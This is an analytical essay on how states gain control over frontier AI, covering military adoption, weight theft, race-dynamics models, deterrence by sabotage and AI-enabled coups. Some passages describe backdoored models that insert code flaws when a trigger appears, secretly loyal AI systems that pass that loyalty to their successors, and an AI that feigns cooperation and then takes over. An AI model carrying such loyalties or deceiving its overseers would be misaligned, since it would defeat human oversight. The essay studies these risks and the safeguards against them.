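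PLA researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Researchers at an artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small drones and complained that the smaller V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. Others criticised tests for using too few cases. Chinese police forces are also trying DeepSeek on surveillance video, but mostly use it to draft documents.

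A request shows what a unit wanted and an award shows who won the work, but neither establishes that the system was delivered or that it worked. CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* covers thousands of earlier requests and finds that the PLA is pursuing AI in every domain of warfare, but it too is limited to requests. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry had used Chinese and foreign models to build intelligence tools, though this is an assessment rather than an observed deployment. Still, there have been so many notices over several years that it is hard to believe nothing came of them.

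### What remains allegation

American officials have also accused the AI companies themselves. A senior official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but published no evidence. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies", which already included Tencent. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies*, points out that military-civil fusion would in theory let the Pentagon list almost any Chinese company with an American presence. Being listed is therefore weak evidence of what a particular company has done.

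Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as 'no basis' amid media reports* (2025) reports Alibaba's denial that it was part of any military-civil fusion strategy. The company sued in June 2026, and on 26 October a judge blocked a rule under which Pentagon contractors could have lost their work for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that the ruling left Alibaba on the Pentagon's blacklist, so the court has yet to decide whether the accusation is true.

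### State assets or private companies?

Many American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively state assets. The best evidence is that China's intelligence law has no clear limit, officials can keep founders in the country, and the security review office reversed a completed sale with a one-sentence decision. Beijing would almost certainly win against a laboratory that openly defied it.

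The Cairo Review disputes this account of how the system normally works. It argues that Beijing steers the companies because it needs the benefits of private ownership, such as ambitious engineers, paying customers and freedom to try unusual designs. A seized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing centres. The Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military, whereas Anthropic has engineers working inside the National Security Agency.

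Both parts of that argument have weaknesses. Travel bans make it harder for talented people to leave the country, but they could still leave the laboratory, and Chinese researchers abroad might decide not to return. The absence of evidence also means less in China, where contracts can be secret and the press cannot investigate freely. The claim is more plausible for DeepSeek or Moonshot than for iFlytek, whose products appear in military purchasing documents. When a company publishes its model weights, the army can benefit from its work without the company's involvement.

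But the Manus founders moved their company abroad and sold it before officials stopped them, which managers of a state asset could hardly have done. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls on China, also say that to their knowledge commercial laboratories, not the government, build the country's most capable models. The Cairo Review's account fits the evidence better for ordinary times. Officials can veto public releases, foreign ownership and travel, while the companies appear to keep custody of their model weights and choose most of their research.

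That could change quickly. The Cairo Review lists possible triggers, including a crisis over Taiwan, serious misuse of a model, or a laboratory becoming indispensable while resisting government guidance. It predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access and control over computing before any formal takeover. A laboratory might then keep its owners but make very few of its own decisions.

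### States without a frontier laboratory

Governments elsewhere can still gain some control, but each of their options leaves important decisions to somebody else.

| Choice | Examples | What the government can decide | What others decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back a national company | France, India | Who may buy the company; part of what it builds, through contracts and compute | Most research and releases; the supply of chips |
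| Host foreign data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Whether the site gets land and power, and on what terms | Which models run there and who uses them; the supply of chips |
| Adapt open-weight models | Singapore, United Arab Emirates | How to use and retrain its copy, and who gets access | Whether there is a better version to download |
| Rely on an ally | Britain, much of the European Union | Whether to buy, and the rules for use at home | Access, updates and withdrawal |

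France has backed Mistral, the strongest European developer. The French public investment bank holds shares in the company, and the armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control, which gives it something close to custody for military work. France can also block foreign takeovers of AI companies, a power similar to the one China used on Manus. Dutch and American investors own large parts of Mistral, but the government can still keep the company French more easily than it can make it a leader, because Mistral has raised much less money than the leading American laboratories.

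India supports its developers with computing power. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, which would be worth about $36 million at $2 per chip per hour. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government might take a small stake in return. Kalash sees this as a new principle that a state supplying compute may claim part of the value it creates. A small stake would give India few votes, and the offer of more chips would probably influence what Sarvam builds more than the stake would.

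The Gulf states have money and energy. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Saudi Arabia has set up its own AI company, Humain, to build more. Hosting data centres gives a government jobs, bargaining power and probably some reserved capacity. It also puts valuable machines, and perhaps model weights, within reach of its police. But a government that seized them might find the weights encrypted, and the US government could stop licensing the chips needed to replace the machines. The Gulf funds' shares in OpenAI and Anthropic bring income and access to executives, but little say over the models.

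Adapting an open-weight model is the cheapest way to get custody. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, and researchers in Abu Dhabi used it as the base for a reasoning model called K2 Think. A government that builds on Qwen has to check what Alibaba trained into it, including the refusals that Chinese registration requires. It also depends on Alibaba continuing to publish its weights. Beijing already restricts exports of core algorithms and could extend those restrictions to the best weights.

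Most American allies buy access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5, but British customers still lost the model under the June export order. Testing gave Britain information about the model but no say in the order. The Cairo Review expects such episodes to push other governments towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off. An ally with enough influence could instead ask for a copy of an American model on its own hardware, as Israel negotiated special rights over the F-35. The copy would keep working if relations worsened, but Washington could probably stop the company from sending it.

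## How the fear of theft and takeover affects the race

Nearly all the laboratories near the frontier are in the United States and China, and officials in each country worry about what the other might take or build. If an American laboratory trains a model that no rival could match for six months, it can spend four of those months testing and fixing the model and still release it first. But if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights on the day training ends, a rival with enough chips may be only a month behind. The laboratory would then lose its lead if it spent four months on tests and the rival spent none.

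Theft could therefore make AI more dangerous even if the thief never misused the model. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models, which leave out a lot but show what the conclusion depends on.

### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

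A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-h$, where $h$ is the hostility between them. At $h=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $h=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can finish first only with a safety level below $s-\Delta$. That is also the rival's chance of ending up with a working AI, so overtaking is worth slightly less than $s-\Delta$ to it. If the rival holds back, the leader succeeds with probability $s$ and the rival gets $(1-h)s$. Holding back is the better choice for the rival as long as

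$$s-\Delta \le (1-h)\,s, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{h}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival to overtake, so it chooses $s=\Delta/h$, or total safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $h$.

With a lead of 0.4 and a hostility of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. To win, the rival would have to choose a safety level below 0.1, so overtaking is worth at most 0.1 to it. Holding back is also worth 0.1 ($0.2\times0.5$), so the rival would overtake if the leader were any more careful. With the same lead and a hostility of 0.4, the leader could choose total safety.

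### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everybody's known |
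| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill matters a lot (maximum 2), hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little (maximum 0.5), hostility 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. That is unrealistic today, since laboratories constantly compare their models on public tests.

The other two columns are closer to reality. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win, so it stays careful, and only weak teams gamble. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams may find that they are evenly matched, and both will cut corners. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, at least when skill matters a lot.

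Low hostility can reverse this, as the second row shows. Even a small lead then lets the leader be careful, and a weak team that knows it is behind has little reason to take risks.

The number of teams also matters, and a state that joins a two-team race with a stolen model adds a third. If every team's capability is known, and the maximum capability and the hostility between teams are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three.

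### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic, because a weaker team sometimes makes a discovery first. They modelled two states, A and B, with scores $k_A$ and $k_B$, and gave A this chance of winning:

$$P(A\ \text{wins}) = \frac{\exp(m\,k_A)}{\exp(m\,k_A)+\exp(m\,k_B)}$$

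The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, A wins 73% of the time at $m=5$ and 98% of the time at $m=20$. When $m$ is low, luck plays a large part and cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so states take fewer risks.

Luck also changes the effect of information. In their main example, with high hostility, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when $m$ is above about 6, and safer below that. The 2013 result about fierce rivals therefore holds only for fairly decisive races. Nobody knows how to measure $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that it rises as a technology gets closer and the remaining steps become clearer, as happened with the atomic bomb between 1940 and 1942.

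In a theoretical race where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the risk is higher than if only the winner's can, because each state bears the full delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This seems closer to AI, where a company that comes second still trains and releases its model.

### Two kinds of spying

A spy may learn how far a rival has got or steal the rival's technology. One recorded meeting could do both, but the two affect the race differently.

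Spying can calm a race if it shows a state that its rival is far behind. Albert Einstein, who had warned Roosevelt about a German bomb, said after the war that he would have done nothing to bring about an American bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. The race intensifies when a state finds that its rival is level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where better information would have helped. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four, while they had 40. The example is weaker support than it looks, because the United States kept building after it learned of its large lead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

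Information about progress also matters if rivals want to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that, when the risk of disaster is high enough, would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first. A spy who could confirm that a rival's training run had ended might help both sides.

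Armstrong and his co-authors did not model stolen technology, but their formula extends to it easily. For example, a theft might cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 while hostility stays at 0.8.

| What happened | Leader's safety | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft | 0.5 | The leader | 50% |
| A theft that the leader detects | 0.125 | The leader | 87.5% |
| A theft that the leader misses | 0.5 | The thief, with safety just under 0.4 | 60% |
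| No theft, but the leader wrongly believes in one | 0.125 | The leader | 87.5% |

A false alarm is as dangerous as a real theft, because the leader cuts corners when it believes a theft has happened. On these numbers, a detected theft is also worse than an undetected one, even though the leader loses the race if the theft goes undetected. If a laboratory could show officials that nobody had taken its weights, that would remove one reason to hurry, so good security might help even if no one ever attacked the laboratory.

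These figures exaggerate the effect. They are based on the assumption that the leader can respond to a theft only by cutting safety, but a real government could retaliate or negotiate. They also reduce capability to a single number, which leaves out the thief's need for chips.

A thief might also become more careful once it had caught up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were volunteers, not governments, but the result is plausible. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard close behind a bitter enemy cuts corners to compete, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies that are exactly level can both pause, provided that the danger is serious enough and their models have not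 gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. Armstrong's 2013 formula would give level teams no safety at all. The results differ because the companies in the newer model can change their speed at any moment in response to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose only once.

A leader can also share technology on conditions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. A laggard that steals the discoveries gets them without making that promise. According to The Cairo Review, Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI, potentially including China.

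### Deterrence by sabotage

The same article describes how each side's fear of the other could lead to state control. If the US government treats AI as an advantage to deny to China, the Chinese government may conclude that American laboratories are part of a national security project, and both governments may then tighten control over their own laboratories. The article also lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push the US government towards a takeover. Two well-known papers argue, for different reasons, that an openly national project would be dangerous.

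In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack first. They argue that if one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would face either a dominant enemy or an AI that nobody controlled, so they would disable the project before it finished.

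One proposed ladder of escalating hostile acts starts with spying on developers' messages and phones. It then moves to stealing weights and secretly sabotaging training runs, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Theft does not stop the victim's project, but it could deny the victim a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully protecting a project against attack and espionage is impractical. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Keeping out a superpower's spies would mean removing many of the researchers, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers,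 and they suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres. They think a "Manhattan Project" for AI in the desert would be easy to see from space and likely to provoke an attack.

This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to laboratories, which is to aim for the highest security level they can. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if such security makes projects hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence has to rest on the threat of missiles, which is much less stable.

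The strongest objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction. They accept that a state might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

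A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but a training run for superintelligence may look from outside like one for a better chatbot. An attack may also come too late, because bombing a data centre would delay the next model but would not destroy a copy of the last one stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, including by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. They admit that this is speculative.

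### The race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for a national race using the assumptions behind it. People who want the United States to race usually believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. But if China believes this too, it will regard an American project as a threat to its survival.

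China's response depends on how well the US project keeps its secrets. If spies can get in, China can steal the research and model weights and keep pace, leaving the United States with little lasting advantage. If they can't, China may attack the project before it finishes. Stronger security also tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, which are easier to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this problem and find none attractive. China might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that no one would have time for safety.

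They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ should also hold back if

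$$10p \ge 2p + (1-p), \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge \tfrac{1}{9}$$

So even an 11% chance that the rival will hold back would be enough.

The argument depends heavily on giving racing alone a value of only 2. If a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, it would race whatever its rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Many advocates of racing seem to believe something like this. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. They accept that a state concerned only with its survival would then build superintelligence.

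They propose verification, which could bring that 20% below 10% and reverse the choice. They expect it to work because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, since the companies most likely to build such a system also run the largest commercial data centres.

A rival would also need plenty of chips to keep pace through espionage, so the trap is weaker against a rival that has too few.

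### What the war games add

As evidence of how states might behave, Katzke and Futerman cite Intelligence Rising, a war game run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players lead governments and AI companies. The organisers, drawing on 43 games over four years, found that players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, which fits the prediction that losers attack. Katzke and Futerman give no figure for how often players stole a model or a government took over a laboratory.

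AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises run during its preparation, usually with around a dozen players each. Because these exercises helped shape the scenario, they can't independently confirm it.

Even hundreds of such games would be weak evidence of how likely a theft is. The organisers decide how hard it is to steal a model and how much the thief gains, and players respond to those rules. Most players are not officials, and nobody is harmed if a simulated war goes badly. People who sign up for an AI crisis game may also be quicker than a real cabinet to believe that a crisis is under way. Games are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, or confusion about who has authority to act.

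### A theft forecast for February 2027

AI 2027 includes the best-known fictional theft of a model. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most capable model at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. One of the company's AI systems detects an unusual transfer, and its leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and some officials want to nationalise the company, but the president holds off. He approves retaliatory cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage because China has hardened its main site. The forecasters evidently expected sabotage to be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

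In the scenario, the theft is still two months away, but Beijing has by now merged its leading laboratories into one national effort and begun concentrating their chips at a single site. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still compete with one another. With its laboratories still separate, China would be less able to use a stolen model at scale than in the scenario.

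The theft may be impossible to confirm by March 2027, because in the forecast OpenBrain tells the White House but not the public. The forecast could therefore still be right if no evidence has emerged by then. An indictment or an official accusation would support it. So would a Chinese model with the same unusual quirks as an American model that nobody outside the laboratory had been able to use, since distillation could not explain the resemblance.

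## Who controls powerful AI once a state has it

The routes described so far give a government very different kinds of control. A state that steals a model's weights can do what it likes with its own copy but has no say over the original. An order like the one against Fable 5 has nearly the opposite effect.

| Route | Holding the system | Using it | Releasing it | Choosing what to build next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
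| Theft of the weights | A copy | Any use of the copy | Can publish the copy, but cannot hold back the original | None without chips, data and staff |
| Distillation | A weaker model of its own | Any use of that model | Can publish that model | Little, since each new round needs a better teacher |
| Purchase | Usually none | Whatever the contract allows | None | None |
| Order to supply | Possibly a copy; no court has ruled | Possibly free of the company's limits | None | Very little |
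| Order to withhold | None | Can shut out other users, but gains no use itself | A veto | Indirect influence |
| Controlling ownership | Full | Full | Full | Full, while the staff stay |
| State programme | Full, over what it builds | Full, over what it builds | Full, over what it builds | Full, while the staff stay |

The officials who exercised these rights in the American cases of 2026 were mostly cabinet members. Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, both without a vote in Congress. A court blocked Hegseth's measures after 27 days, and Lutnick withdrew his order before any court had ruled on it. In China, a review office inside the state planning agency reversed the sale of Manus, and the company had no independent court to appeal to.

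Access to an AI model can matter as much as formal authority over it. When a model runs on a classified network, only officers and administrators with login credentials can use it. A minister depends on them, and they can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a reporter.

### The people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI could remove this dependence. If AI could do all these jobs, a very small group might seize power without winning anyone over. The paper is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

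Their estimate of the size of an AI workforce starts from a forecast that the largest AI company will have about $10^{23}$ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6}\ \text{copies} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}\ \text{copies}$$

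Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American employee. So even the low figure, a million copies, would equal almost five million workers, more than twice the civilian staff of the US government. The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and AI may be less efficient than a brain.

A coup may need little force. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. In a partly automated army, a plotter might need to control only enough machines to make everyone else hesitate.

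### Machines loyal to one person

The simplest danger is that a leader openly demands AI systems that obey him. Suppose an army facing a powerful enemy buys robots to replace some of its soldiers, and the president, as commander-in-chief, wants them to follow his orders. The supplier trains them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

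Governments have started to automate office work, though not on this scale. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece, cites a government inventory that listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. The count is a poor measure of power, because a program that summarises letters and one that decides who gets a benefit would each count as one use.

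The lawyer Alan Rozenshtein told Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, that AI of the next three to five years could greatly increase a president's control over the executive branch, even if it isn't superhuman. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons. A president could use AI to apply his preferences to decisions at every level more consistently than any human staff could. AI systems would not resign or leak, whereas conscientious employees exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Officials could act before a court could stop them, and it might be hard to prove that a government system had, say, hacked a rival politician.

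There are good objections to this part of the argument. Human reluctance is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Machines trained to refuse illegal orders might do better. Machines also need people to supply electricity, make spare parts and repair them, so a ruler who had replaced the army could still face a strike by technicians. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to take over physical work too, and cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1. But that estimate doesn't show that robots could do the work.

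### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system could also secretly serve someone. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company that has replaced its researchers with AI. He could tell these systems to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army that later bought one of those successors might test it thoroughly and still not detect the loyalty.

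Researchers have tested a simpler version of secret loyalty in AI models. In a 2024 experiment, they trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only ask it questions did not.

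These experiments show that a planted fault can go undetected in some tests, and that access helps auditors a great deal. They don't show that a model could pursue one person's interests across many unfamiliar situations, which would be much harder. Davidson and colleagues say that, at present, deceptive models are easy to catch and inserting a loyalty without coworkers noticing would be very difficult. Their worry depends on AI doing most of the research, with few people watching.

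A few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, OpenAI's much weaker 2019 model. This is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened. If progress stays closer to today's pace, rivals and open-weight models will probably catch up before a small group can do much with its lead.

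Access to some models has already been restricted, as in the early releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6. But in June there were more than 100 organisations approved to use Mythos 5, so access was far from limited to one person. Davidson and colleagues accept that the most dangerous abilities should not be public, but would give access to people who could watch each other, such as auditors, security staff and representatives of every major party.

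A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone using AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, without human staff to keep it under control. A system with goals of its own could pretend to cooperate and then take over. This risk might put off a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one could go ahead and do even more harm.

### One project or several

If the danger comes from a few people controlling a system that nobody else can match, the number of projects matters a great deal. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, and some of the same people worked on both, so the two don't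 provide independent support for each other.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help in securing them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so a rival might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew big enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which could respond to better security by trying harder.

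A merger's effect on speed is just as uncertain. Pooling several companies' chips would allow larger training runs, but one large organisation would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. Forethought points out that a faster project might be safer, because a longer lead would give it more time to stop and test its systems. But leaders who had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically hard to use that time. China might also merge its own laboratories, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

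Merging Western AI companies would end the race between them. Regulation might achieve much of the same benefit, and rivals also push each other to be safer, for instance by looking for faults in each other's models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, described in the previous section, shows how a merger could increase the danger. If every team knows every other team's capability, the maximum capability is 1 and hostility is 0.5, their formula gives a 53% chance of disaster with three teams and 42% with two, so merging two laboratories lowers the risk. But if the merger alarms the remaining rival and hostility rises to 1, the chance becomes 67%, higher than before the merger.

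Forethought finds the effect of a single project on concentration of power much easier to predict, and expects an increase. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and no outside experts would have the skill to check its work. It would also be closer to the government. Its designers could build in limits, such as licensing many companies to adapt the model and sell access to it. But officials could drop such a rule, whereas companies competing for customers have to keep selling access.

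Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but that the overall effect is very unclear. This seems about right, since the benefits depend mainly on how China reacts, which is hard to predict, whereas the loss of outside competitors is certain.

### Company executives or public officials

When several private companies build advanced AI, unelected people still make major decisions about its use. When Anthropic kept its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, a company decided what a democratic government's military could do with a tool the government had paid for. People who admired that decision might feel differently about a company that refused for worse reasons. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for safety testing may lose customers to a rival that does not.

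AI companies can also gain influence over the government that regulates them. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. AI models could also influence government. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that staff in every branch use the same few models to research policy and draft memos, so a slight bias could affect thousands of documents. Davidson and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which a company with a lasting monopoly could grow so much faster than the rest of the economy that it would own most of the country's resources without breaking the law.

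One argument for having several AI companies is that they can keep each other and the government in check. Competitors have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a rival's model and a good reason to publish what they find. A president who wants illegal help needs at least one company to agree and the others to join in or keep quiet. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, which suggests that a company's staff may sometimes defend a competitor.

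Competition seems to restrain companies more than it restrains the government. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. As long as one capable company will make a deal, the others' refusals achieve little beyond publicity and delay.

The companies also depend heavily on the executive branch, which buys their products, licenses chip exports and can bring antitrust cases against them. The Foundation for American Innovation compares this leverage to the pressure the Biden White House put on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts ruled that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the people suing had no right to bring the case, and it did not decide whether the pressure was legal. AI companies might also do what they think officials want without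 being asked, and government ownership of shares in all of them, which some have proposed, could strengthen that habit.

### Systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for a government. The paper calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". Such an agent would break the law whenever the benefit to its boss outweighed the risk of getting caught.

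The threat of punishment restrains human officials but not AI agents. O'Keefe et al. give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay. He can't sue an AI warden, because it isn't a legal person. If the state is immune from lawsuits and the AI deceived the medical staff, he has no one to sue. O'Keefe et al. propose keeping AI agents out of certain government jobs unless their developers can show that they reliably follow the law, just as some criminal convictions disqualify people from the FBI or the army.

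Law-following AI would be most useful against plainly illegal orders. In a 2024 case about presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering Navy commandos to kill a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and a law-following drone would refuse too. Every copy would also behave in roughly the same way, so a plotter couldn't get around a refusal by trying another unit.

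The safeguard is much weaker when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, officials may disagree about who is legally in charge, and an AI system would need a rule for choosing between them. The president's lawyers could write an opinion approving the operation. Someone could also give the system false information, such as a report that the legislators it must arrest have joined an armed rebellion. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that most laws were written for people. An act that is harmless when one person does it might cause a lot of harm when millions of fast AI agents do it, and a law that depends on intent is hard to apply to software.

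An AI system that follows the law doesn't protect people from bad laws. In China, it might treat Article 7 of the intelligence law as an instruction to help the security services. It also wouldn't resist an elected leader who first changed the law to allow what they wanted to do.

The greatest weakness in a secret military programme is that it may hold the model's weights. Its engineers could retrain the model to obey orders, and nobody outside would see the new instructions. Some officers would also want to do this for honest reasons, since an enemy might trick a law-following weapon into refusing a lawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues consider banning governments from using AI agents, but doubt that this would be wise because the public would lose faster and better services.

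### Shared custody and outside audits

Under shared custody, no one can copy, retrain or deploy the model alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review the code for each training run and that different teams control different stages. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number calculated from the whole file, and keeping copies of that number in several safe places. If someone later changed even one weight, a newly calculated fingerprint would almost certainly differ from the stored one.

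These measures would make it hard for one official to alter a model quietly. But a fingerprint taken after training can't reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training, and none of the measures would stop a group whose members all agreed to alter the model. The American military's rule that two people must be present for many tasks involving nuclear weapons has a similar limit. It guards against a rogue officer but not against a reckless president, who can order a launch alone.

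An outside auditor could look for loyalties that insiders worked together to plant in a model. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the auditor must not answer to the president, because the executive branch would have no reason to look for a bias in its own favour. It proposes the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or a new body with similar independence. The auditor would need the model's weights and training data, since questioning the model was not enough on its own in the auditing experiment.

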